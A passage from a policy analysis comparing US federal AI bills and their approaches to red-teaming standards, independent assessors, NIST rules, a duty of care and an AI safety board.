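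Trahan put forward revisions in November 2026, four months after introducing the bill. The most useful changes to the July text for red teaming would be small: a yearly review of the assessment rules, a deadline for IVOs to try newly published attacks, and power to lower the thresholds. Making IVOs independent of the companies that hire them would be harder, because it would change who chooses and pays them.

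### Other ways to set a federal minimum

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main alternatives for testing differ in who would decide what developers must do, and the university's attack on many conversations at once shows why that matters.

Senator Maria Cantwell would have NIST set the standards and require continuous testing. Developers could then compare their methods with one public text, and nobody could choose an assessor with a more lenient standard. Continuous testing would also mean that nobody had to wait for a six-monthly report. But a developer that tested single conversations every day would still miss the new attack until NIST changed its standard. Given NIST's record with its earlier guidance, Cantwell's approach would need a faster procedure for urgent additions.

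Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care, which would leave the standard largely to courts. A developer that ignored the university's paper could be liable even if its competitors had ignored it too, as the tugs' owner was in *The T.J. Hooper*. No official would need to update the standard. However, the developer would learn what the duty required only after a lawsuit, and a court could hardly undo harm such as an attack on a power grid.

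Opponents in Congress blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. A board could combine several kinds of expertise and would be harder for one cabinet secretary to control than an under secretary would be. But it would need enough members to act, so the law creating it should include a way to handle vacancies like those that have prevented changes to the voting-machine guidelines.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. An outline can settle the broad division of power, but most of the FRONTIER Act's weaknesses are in details, such as who starts a seven-day clock, that appear only once someone drafts the clauses.

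In September 2026 a coalition demanded in a letter that government set the standards. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this demand, because IVOs write their own methods but an official must approve them. The Act could go further without losing its flexibility. The under secretary's rules for assessments could require every IVO to use independent red teams, give them a minimum number of days, and retest a model when a serious new attack appears. IVOs would then compete on methods above that minimum, and a developer looking for a lenient assessor could not find one allowed to do less.
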